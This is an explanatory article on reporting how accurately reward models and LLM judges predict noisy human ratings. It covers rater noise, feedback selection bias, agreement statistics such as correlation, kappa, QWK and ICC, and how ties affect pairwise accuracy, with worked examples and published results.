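# Reporting the accuracy of models that predict noisy human ratings

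## What is predicted, and why human ratings are noisy

Many computer systems predict how people will rate things, such as how many stars a viewer will give a film, what mark an examiner will give an essay, or which of two chatbot answers a reader will prefer. Developers fit such a system, called a predictor, to existing human ratings and then test it on ratings they did not use for fitting. A reward model is a predictor that scores chatbot answers by estimating how much people will like them. Developers use these scores to train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

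A reward model agrees with a human label when it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Random guessing would agree on about 50% of pairs. In *DualEval* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models, a proprietary reward model agreed with the human choice on 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, excluding ties. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model is good. It is well above the 57.3% a public reward model achieved, but below the proprietary model's own 87.5% on maths. The gap between coding and maths could mean that the model is worse at judging code or that people are less predictable about code, and the two percentages don't show which.

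A model's accuracy at predicting human ratings is easier to interpret when we know how often people agree with each other. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the reward model agreed with the labellers who provided its training data 72.4% of the time, and those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they had agreed with one another on 95% of pairs, 72.4% would have been a poor result. Agreement also varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs of long research reports, and agreed less about arts and daily life than about law.

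### Rating formats and their predictors

Raters may score items on a numeric scale. In HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, three to five people score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The usual predictor is a regression model, which outputs a number and is trained to reduce the average squared difference between its output and the raters' scores. This training pulls the output towards the mean score. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, the best output is 3, even though no rater chose 3.

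A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button has only two values, so the natural predictor outputs the probability that the user will press thumbs-up. Satisfaction after a conversation is a rating of the whole exchange, which companies can ask for in a survey or infer from what users write. *WildFeedback* (2024) infers it from what users write. GPT-4 drafts rubrics for satisfaction and dissatisfaction from conversations that already have thumbs labels, and the rubrics are then used to score other conversations by remarks such as "thank you" or "revise it".

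In the fourth format the rater sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The raters never supply a score here, so the reward model has to work backwards from choices to scores. Nearly all reward models do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A:

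$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. If A's score minus B's is 1, the chance is 73%, and it rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. During training, the loss for each human choice is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the formula gave to the answer the rater chose. The loss is 0.13 if that answer scored 2 higher than the other and 2.13 if it scored 2 lower, so training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

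The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability, and a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also places all answers on a single scale: if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it implies that A beats C 88% of the time, whether or not real people behave that way. Calibration concerns whether people actually split 73 to 27 when the difference is 1. A model can predict which answer people prefer well while getting those probabilities wrong.

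### True score and rater noise

Two examiners read the same essay, and one gives it a 3 and the other a 4. Measurement theory splits each rating into two parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{true score} + \text{rater noise}$$

The true score is the average rating the item would get from an unlimited number of raters drawn from the same population. Rater noise is the difference between one rating and that average. If the essay's true score is 3.4, the two examiners' ratings of 3 and 4 have noise of −0.4 and +0.6. The same definitions apply to pairs if a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. The true score is then the share of the population that prefers A. If that share is 70%, every vote has noise, +0.3 if it is for A and −0.7 if it is for B.

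An item's true score is specific to one population and one wording of the question. It includes any preference that everyone in the population shares, such as liking long answers regardless of content.

Noise defined this way averages to zero over the population, and the typical error in the mean of $n$ independent ratings is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If single ratings typically differ from the true score by 1 point, the mean of 4 ratings differs by about 0.5 and the mean of 25 by about 0.2.

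### Why raters disagree

Rater noise is the variation left over, so it includes things that have little in common. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) separates mistakes, where a label doesn't match the rater's own judgment, from cases where raters faithfully apply different standards. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, distinguishes random from systematic variation. How much adding raters will help depends on which kind of variation is present.

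Slips and inattention are the simplest case. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated on a 100-point scale, one rater gave the same answer a 47 on one occasion and a 1 on another, though the chatbot had only repeated the user's question word for word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, infer that the rater had not read the answer the first time. Random slips average out over more raters, but people who click at random still pull every item's score towards the middle. If 80% of attentive raters prefer A to B and 10% of all raters click at random, the observed share preferring A approaches 77% as more people vote. Random clicking therefore preserves the order of the items but shrinks the distances between them.

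Raters also use the scale differently. A strict rater may give a 2 and a generous one a 4 to an answer they think equally good. These differences cancel out when each item has many randomly drawn raters. With two or three, they often don't, and an item can score low just because its raters were strict. Strictness doesn't affect comparisons between items if the same people rate every item. Asking raters to choose between two answers also removes its effect, since a strict rater is strict with both.

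The amount of noise in an item's ratings depends on what raters are asked to do with it. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared two rating formats, using 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers. Two students judged each pair, once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the answers. The two students agreed slightly more often when choosing directly, giving the same verdict (A, B or neither) on 59% of pairs, compared with 54% when verdicts were computed from their scores. A student who judged the same pair in both formats gave the same verdict only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students using one format. Most of the pairs that caused the sharpest disagreements in one format did not do so in the other.

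Real differences of taste are common in preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, even after excluding pairs where every preference was slight. By their analysis of a sample, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, against 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. These shares are rough, because the researchers judged the causes themselves, and three of them labelling the same examples agreed only moderately. Still, much of what a reward model treats as noise seems to come from people wanting different things. Adding raters measures this kind of disagreement more precisely but does not remove it. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, a thousand votes will show close to that split, and the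 mean will be accurate about the population while misdescribing a large part of it.

People also make up some answers on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to Philip Converse's 1964 work on public opinion, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave replies that seemed random. In Ghafouri and colleagues' clearest example, a PRISM rater saw "Hello" answered with a polite offer of help and scored that same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

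In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justified each choice on a new page. In 200 trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of those trials, and many praised the answer they had rejected. This is good evidence that people's stated reasons are unreliable, but weaker evidence that their choices are, because someone could miss the swap and still make their original choice the next day.

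When raters invent answers, the random part of those answers averages out. But invented answers often follow a cue that every rater sees, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answer options. The cue shifts the ratings in the same direction, so the shift becomes part of the true score and adding more raters won't remove it.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

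The best-known response to unreliable raters is to drop them. In a position paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model's scores to train a language model, Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure how dropping raters affects labels. Their headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request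 in other words.

For the flip figure, the researchers measured how inconsistent each rater was. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, took the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, and divided it by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how the person rated. Most raters had a ratio below 1. The researchers then split the raters at the median, drew five at a time for each prompt, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

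Compared with draws from all the raters, using only the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Seventeen of 150 is 11%, not the headline 18.6%. The headline figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%. That sum would not measure the effect of removing inconsistent raters, so 11% is the safer number to quote.

Even that number is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues chose prompts to provoke disagreement, aiming 64% of them at the middle three of eleven harm levels, and a majority vote among five raters flips easily on such prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many labels flip when a random half of the raters is removed, which is the obvious comparison. Their ratio can also make a rater who distinguishes the mild prompts in a theme from the serious ones look less consistent than a rater who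 condemns the whole theme. The consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, perhaps because careless people are lenient, or perhaps because severe people look consistent on this measure. Either way, the filter changed the pool's average opinion as well as the amount of noise, and anyone who filters raters should expect the same.

### Ratings from people who choose to answer

All of this assumes that the raters are a representative sample of the population. Paid raters score every item they are shown, but users of a product choose when to rate. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users leave feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks.

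Suppose 800 out of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user, and 2% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. This produces 16 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, so the dashboard shows 29% satisfaction when the true figure is 80%. Collecting more feedback cannot help, because a million conversations with the same response rates would also show 29%.

Real feedback can be just as lopsided. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction, though the corrected figure depends on the correction's assumptions. About 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations behind *WildFeedback* contained a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and those showing dissatisfaction outnumbered those showing satisfaction by about five to two.

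The standard correction for nonresponse is post-stratification, which sorts the conversations into similar groups, estimates quality within each group, and weights the groups by their true sizes. It works if the users in each group who respond resemble those who don't, which the analyst cannot see. A predictor tested only on rated conversations has the same problem, because its accuracy has been measured only for users who respond.

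### Noisy training labels and noisy test labels

Rater noise in the training labels can make a predictor less accurate, whereas noise in the test labels lowers its measured accuracy without changing the predictor itself.

Predictors tolerate a good deal of random error, because the errors go in both directions and largely cancel when a model is fitted to thousands of pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a reward model's training labels with random ones, which made about a quarter of the labels wrong, since a random label is right half the time. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

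Errors in test labels do not cancel out in this way, because each wrong label counts a correct prediction as an error. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, the undamaged model's measured accuracy would drop from 84.3% to about 67%. Even a perfect predictor would score only 75%. Adding more test pairs of the same quality would make the lowered figure more precise but would not correct it. The 73% at the start likewise combines the model's errors and the raters' noise in unknown proportions.

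## Agreement statistics for ratings on a scale

When a model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, it is either right or wrong, but when it predicts a rating on a scale, it can also be nearly right. There are many statistics for scoring near misses, and they can give completely different results for the same predictions.

Suppose examiners gave a set of essays scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in equal numbers, on a scale that runs to 5, and a predictor always scores one point too high. The predictor ranks the essays perfectly but gets every score wrong. Its Pearson correlation with the examiners is 1.00, while its unweighted kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance.

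In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the human score for item $i$ and $m_i$ is the predictor's score. Bars mark means and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. In the example, the human mean is 2.5, the predictor's mean is 3.5, and both variances are 1.25.

### Correlations

Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

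Pearson's correlation is 1.00 whenever predictions and ratings fall exactly on a rising straight line, so it ignores a constant offset and a stretched or squeezed scale. The example predictor would still get 1.00 if it scored every item ten points too high. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, warns that two raters can correlate perfectly while one scores consistently higher than the other.

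Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. Kendall's tau-b counts pairs of items instead:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the human and the predictor put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and $T_m$ is the number tied only in the predictor's scores. Both rank statistics are 1.00 in the example. They ignore the distances between scores, as well as everything Pearson correlation ignores. A predictor that gave 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0 for the four human scores would get 1.00 on both, but its Pearson correlation would be 0.80.

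### Error sizes

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) measure how far off the predictions are, in points on the scale:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |h_i-m_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-m_i)^2}$$

MAE and RMSE are both 1.00 in the example. RMSE gives large errors more weight: a predictor that is exactly right on half the essays and two points off on the rest has an MAE of 1.00 and an RMSE of 1.41. Neither measure accounts for how easy the scores were to predict. Someone who gave every essay 2.5 without reading it would have the same MAE as the perfect ranker in the example.

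R-squared makes the comparison with that lazy guess explicit:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (h_i-m_i)^2}{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}$$

Guessing the mean human score every time gives an R-squared of 0. The example predictor gets $1 - 1/1.25 = 0.20$, and one that was two points too high would get −2.20. A low R-squared can result from either a bad offset or bad ordering, and its value depends on how much the human scores vary. Some papers also use the name for the square of Pearson's correlation, which would be 1.00 here.

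### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa starts from the share of items with identical scores, $P_o$, and subtracts the share expected if both raters kept their overall score frequencies but assigned the scores at random, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

The example predictor never matches the human, so $P_o$ is 0. The two sets of scores share only the values 2, 3 and 4, and each set has a quarter of its scores at each of these, so $P_e$ is 3/16. Kappa is therefore −0.23. Kappa penalizes a one-point miss and a four-point miss equally, so it is poorly suited to most rating scales.

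Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) fixes this by penalising each disagreement by its squared size. If $O_{ab}$ is the observed share of items that the human scored $a$ and the predictor scored $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}$$

The average squared disagreement in the example is 1, against 3.5 by chance, so QWK is 0.71. In automated essay scoring, where 0.70 is a common pass mark, a predictor that got every score wrong would pass. A little algebra shows what goes into the figure:

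$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,\sigma_h\sigma_m}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2+(\bar h-\bar m)^2}$$

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) equals Pearson's correlation if the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same spread, and is closer to zero otherwise. A QWK below 1 doesn't by itself show whether the predicted scores are offset from the human ratings, have the wrong spread or are poorly ordered.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. The top of the fraction measures how much the raters actually disagree, and the bottom measures how much they would disagree by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It differs from kappa mainly in estimating chance disagreement from all raters' pooled scores. In the example, alpha is 0.67 with squared distances, slightly below QWK, and −0.28 when all mismatches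 count equally. Alpha ignores who gave which score, so it can't show which rater disagrees with the others.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variance in ratings into parts due to items, to raters' general strictness, and to everything else. For a single rating by a randomly chosen rater,

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

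If the examiner and the predictor count as two raters, ICC(2,1) is $1.25/(1.25+0.5+0) = 0.71$. ICC(3,1) leaves out the strictness term and gives 1.00, so an ICC of 0.9 is hard to interpret without the version number. ICC(2,k), for the average of $k$ raters, divides the last two terms of the denominator by $k$. None of these versions measures the size of the errors in points, and all of them are higher when the items differ more.

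### Statistics about the predictor and statistics about the raters

MAE, RMSE, R-squared and the three correlations normally compare a predictor with human scores, so they describe the predictor, though noise in the human ratings also affects them. Kappa, alpha and the ICC began as measures of agreement among people. If they are calculated only from human ratings, they describe the raters, and replacing the predictor wouldn't change them.

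The same statistic can measure a model's agreement with humans or its consistency with itself. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses the ICC and alpha to compare human scores with those of an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade text. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) instead uses alpha to compare a judge with itself. GPT-4o scored each answer five times, and alpha across the five scores was 0.91. Removing the grading criteria and the reference answer from the prompt barely changed alpha, which fell to 0.90, but lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.49.

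Adding a predictor to a pool of human raters and computing one alpha for the group is also uninformative. With five people and one predictor, ten of the fifteen pairs of raters don't involve the predictor, so agreement among the people could raise alpha even if the predictor is bad.

### Ties, rounding and two-point scales

Satisfaction may vary smoothly, but a thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating records only two levels. Suppose satisfaction is normally distributed, and people press thumbs-up if their satisfaction is above the median and thumbs-down if it is below. Even with no rater noise, a predictor that outputs each person's exact level of satisfaction would have a correlation of only 0.80 with the ratings.

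When thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings split users at the median, a perfect predictor's Pearson correlation with them is only 0.80, because the scale is coarse. The predictor scores a delighted user higher than a mildly pleased one, but both press thumbs-up, so the difference in their scores lowers the correlation. The 0.80 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut (0.399) divided by the standard deviation of a 50–50 variable (0.5). If 90% of users press thumbs-up, the same calculation gives 0.58. If people use all five points of a five-point scale equally often, the perfect predictor gets 0.94.

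Rank statistics have the same problem. On the median split, the perfect predictor has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 and a tau-b of 0.71, because half of all pairs are tied in the human ratings but not in the predictions. Tau-b corrects fully for ties only when the ratings and the predictions tie the same pairs, though it is often described simply as correcting for ties.

Making an ordinary predictor's output coarse too throws away more information. A predictor that correlates 0.50 with the underlying satisfaction will correlate 0.40 with a median-split rating, and only 0.33 if its own output is also split at the median. Coarse output does work for a perfect predictor, because its yes/no predictions then match every button press.

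Rounding has a similar effect on finer scales. Yamauchi and colleagues combined GPT-4o's five scores for each answer and compared the results with human scores. The correlation was 0.666 using the average, 0.648 using the median and 0.647 using the most common score. They suggest that an average can express 4.5 when the judge's scores are split between 4 and 5, while the other two usually can't. The usual forms of kappa and QWK need whole-number categories, so continuous predictions have to be rounded before computing them. Correlations should be computed on the unrounded predictions.

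### When most ratings are the same

If 90% of users are satisfied, a model that always predicts "satisfied" is 90% accurate. Its kappa is 0, because the agreement expected by chance is also 90%. Its Pearson correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the predictions, which is zero.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If two raters each use one label 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance and gives a kappa of −0.05. With the same 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.44 if both raters used the common label 90% of the time, and 0.80 if they used the two labels equally.

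Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which critics call a paradox. The low value makes sense once the rare label is considered separately. If two raters each use that label on 5% of items and agree on 90% of items overall, they disagreed every time either of them used it. If the rare label means "dissatisfied", they never agreed that a user was dissatisfied. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable on lopsided data. That stability is a drawback for testing predictors, because a predictor that always answers "satisfied" gets an AC1 of 0.89.

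For rare outcomes, researchers often report precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, and recall, the share of real cases that the predictor flags. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect dissatisfaction from what people typed after a ChatGPT answer. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision as the flagging threshold loosens. Their best result was about 33%. The baseline for this measure is the score from random guessing, which here was 17.8%, the share of messages that followed an answer the user had marked as dissatisfying. The same small model scored 32% from ChatGPT's answer alone, so the user's reply may have added very little.

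### Mixed and narrow sets of items

A predictor's correlation with human scores depends on the set of items it is tested on. Suppose half the essays come from an easy exam with a mean score of 4 and half from a hard exam with a mean of 2. Within each exam, the human scores and the predictions both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.30. If the predictor gets both exam means right, the correlation over all the essays is 0.65. Even if the correlation within each exam were zero, the overall correlation would still be 0.50, because the predictor would still give higher scores on average to essays from the easy exam.

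Narrowing the range has the opposite effect. Take a predictor whose output is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.80 and R-squared is 0.44. If the human scores have half that spread, perhaps because someone removed the obviously good and bad essays, the correlation drops to 0.55 and R-squared to −1.25. The RMSE is 0.75 in both cases because the predictor's errors are the same size.

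Correlations with human ratings are hard to compare between datasets because they depend partly on how noisy and how spread out the ratings are. *ChatChecker* (2025), a system for testing chatbots, includes a GPT-4o rater whose scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on a set of casual conversations, but only 0.22 to 0.27 on three sets of task-oriented ones. GPT-4o may be worse at judging task-oriented conversations, or the human ratings in those sets may be noisier or closer together. Readers can't tell which from the correlations alone. Reporting the standard deviation of the human ratings in each set would help by showing how spread out they are.

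Averaging ratings before correlating them can make the correlation much higher. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven voice models. Across individual conversations, ratings of how natural a conversation felt correlated 0.63 with overall satisfaction. Across the seven models' average ratings, every pair of rating dimensions correlated above 0.94. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual conversations, and seven points can easily fall near a line. A correlation across models shows how well a measure ranks models, but a measure that ranks them well can still be unreliable for individual conversations.

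### A study of satisfaction in dialogue

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, predicted how satisfied a given user would be with a given chatbot reply, on a scale from 1 to 5. The users were Chinese speakers planning things such as trips and gifts. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, a summary of how the user had rated replies in other kinds of task, then adjusted its scores to match the distribution of that user's past ratings. They tested this method on 6,474 replies rated by 90 users. The last column below is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding replies that the user scored 3 or lower.

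| Method | Pearson | QWK | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Reusing the user's score for the most similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Showing the model similar past replies with their scores | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A few worked examples, nothing about the user | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The best method leads on every measure, but it isn't very accurate. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings is 0.36, so even the best straight-line rescaling of its scores would explain only 13% of the variance in the ratings.

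Pearson and QWK are equal in the first row, as expected, because the adjustment gives the predictions roughly the mean and spread of the user's past ratings. In the third row QWK is about a fifth of Pearson, so those predictions must have had a badly wrong mean or spread. The F1 of 0.02 suggests that the method hardly ever predicted a low score correctly.

F1 needs a baseline, because 84% of the ratings in the full dataset were 4 or 5. If the tested replies had the same mix, flagging every reply as unsatisfactory would give an F1 of 0.27. Three of the four methods in the table do no better than that, and the best one beats it by about 0.10.

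Part of the correlation also comes from mixing users together. Some people give high scores to almost everything, so a predictor that uses each user's identity will correlate with the ratings even if it can't separate good replies from bad ones. On a subset of 20 users, Wang and colleagues shifted all of the model's scores for each user and type of task by a constant, so that the average matched that user's past average. Apart from rounding, such a shift can't improve the order of one user's replies within a task type, but it raised the overall Pearson correlation from 0.30 to 0.35. The gain must therefore have come mostly from differences between users.

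Knowing which users rate generously helps predict a score, but it doesn't help a developer choose the better of two replies for the same user. The right measure for that is the within-user correlation, which is computed after subtracting each user's mean from both the ratings and the predictions. Wang and colleagues define this measure but don't report it in their main results table.

### BenGER's choice of statistics

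*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of German legal reasoning in which language models write solutions to law exam cases and an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marks them out of 100. To test the judge, the researchers took 45 solutions, 30 by people (half of them with AI help) and 15 by language models. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing where it came from. The researchers then chose statistics so that each would catch a failure the others could miss.

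The judge's marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average. The researchers also computed Spearman's correlation because the benchmark is meant to rank systems. A judge that was 20 points too strict on every solution could get the same correlations, so they reported the mean absolute error (MAE), which was 10.8 points. The judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, so its errors went in both directions and an overall correction for strictness would not reduce them.

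Passing, which here takes 50 points, matters a great deal in German legal education. A judge's scores can correlate well and have small errors but still misclassify many borderline candidates. Cohen's kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. Unweighted kappa suits this question because, with only two categories, all disagreements are the same size.

The last figure, an ICC(2,k) of 0.84, is the reliability of the three reviewers' average rating. It limits how well any judge could appear to do, and it implies a reliability of about 0.64 for a single reviewer. Nagl and colleagues say that the ICCs aren't statistics about the judge. Their main criterion is a separate test of whether the judge could replace one of the reviewers.

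They also note that the reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, and conclude that the judge falls within the range of human disagreement. The 23.9 can't be compared directly with the judge's 10.8, because the gap between the extremes of three marks is much larger than a typical error. If the reviewers' marks are roughly normally distributed, an average gap of 23.9 implies that a fourth reviewer's mark would typically be about 13 points from the average of the other three. That is still more than 10.8, so the conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin than the raw figures suggest.

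Reporting several statistics also helped when one could not be calculated. On some parts of the marking scheme, the judge gave all 15 AI-written solutions the same mark, which left the Pearson correlation undefined, but the MAE was still available. The main weakness is the small sample. With 45 solutions, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.86.

### Should there be one headline number?

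A single number lets people rank two predictors when they have to choose between them. Committing to one statistic in advance also makes it harder for a researcher to compute ten and lead with the most flattering. Readers can compare papers only if the papers report the same statistic.

The choice of statistic can determine which predictor scores better. The table below compares the predictor that is always one point too high with a cautious one, which gives a 2 to every essay the examiners scored 1 or 2 and a 3 to every essay they scored 3 or 4.

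| Statistic | One point too high | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| MAE | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| R-squared | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The cautious predictor makes half the error and gets half the scores exactly right, yet it has a lower QWK. The other predictor is better for someone who only wants to rank essays or who can subtract a point from every score, but the cautious one is better for someone who has to send the scores to students unchanged.

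A model's headline QWK can also rise when its predictions become less accurate. A regression model trained to minimise squared error makes predictions that vary less than the human scores. If its Pearson correlation with those scores is 0.60, its QWK is about 0.53 before rounding. Stretching the predictions until they are as spread out as the human scores raises QWK to 0.60. It also raises RMSE from 0.80 to 0.89 standard deviations of the human scores and cuts R-squared from 0.36 to 0.20, while the Pearson correlation doesn't change.

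On a second dataset, of 584 rated sessions, Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores of a language model that had no information about the users' past ratings. The adjustment improved MAE from 1.05 to 0.79 and left Pearson correlation at 0.16, but it lowered F1 for finding dissatisfied users from 0.52 to 0.34. It would therefore look clearly successful, ineffective or seriously harmful, depending on which of the three was the main metric reported.

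A single headline number is defensible if it matches what people will do with the predictions and the researchers choose it before seeing the results. A rank correlation suits a system that sorts items, RMSE suits one whose scores people will use directly, and error rates at the threshold suit one that triggers an action. It should come with the Pearson correlation and the mean and standard deviation of both sets of scores. Those five numbers take one line, and the average squared error follows from them:

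$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2-2\,r\,\sigma_h\sigma_m+(\bar h-\bar m)^2$$

Readers who prefer R-squared or QWK as the headline statistic can also calculate it from the five numbers. They would need the full table of human scores and predictions to calculate rank correlations or error rates at a threshold.

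## Accuracy on pairwise preferences

When people choose between two answers instead of scoring them, the usual statistic is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(\text{preferred}_i) > r(\text{rejected}_i)\,\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1, a hit, if the inequality holds and as 0 if it doesn't.

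Some LLM judges read both answers at once and name the better one, and their verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of correct and incorrect mathematical proofs, requires such judges to give the same verdict in both orders. This rule lowers chance accuracy from the usual 50%. If an inconsistent verdict counts as wrong, a judge that guesses independently in each order scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%.

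### Ties and weak preferences

The formula doesn't handle pairs that a person called a tie, and benchmarks usually leave them out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *DualEval* both do this. The resulting accuracy covers only the pairs on which someone had a preference.

Dropping weak preferences as well raises the figure further. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 85% of the pairs where their preference is clear and 58% of those where it is weak. If the preference is weak in 40% of the pairs, the model's accuracy is 74% on all pairs and 85% without the weak ones. Dropping them can be reasonable because their labels are the noisiest, and it also raises the best score that any model could reach. But a reader who doesn't know about the filter would think a model reported at 85% was much better than one reported at 74%, even if they were the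 same model.

Models can also produce ties. A typical reward model outputs a number with many decimal places and rarely gives two answers the same score, but an LLM judge that scores each answer out of ten often does. Suppose such a judge is right on 60 pairs, wrong on 20 and tied on 20. Its accuracy is 60% if ties count as misses, 70% if they earn half a point, and 75% if the researchers drop them.

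The formula above counts ties as misses, so a judge's accuracy can fall below chance. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses this rule on a benchmark of answers written in different styles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model that scored each answer separately, got 43.8% overall and 33.0% on writing tasks. It probably gave both answers in many pairs the same score. Giving ties half credit would have shown whether its other judgments were better than guessing.

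Dropping model ties is more generous, because the model's own output then determines which pairs count. *SESSE* (2026) proposes splitting an LLM judge's comparison into several votes, and reports the method's accuracy only on pairs where the votes don't tie. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 3.5% of pairs tied. An ordinary judgment by the same model was right on 69.5% of the tied pairs and 94.5% of the others, so the omitted pairs were much harder. With a weaker judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, 21.3% of pairs tied. The method's accuracy was 66.3% without the ties, but it would be 62.8% with half credit for them and 52.2% if they counted as misses. Qwen2-VL-7B's ordinary judgment, which always picks a side, was right on 69.1% of all pairs.

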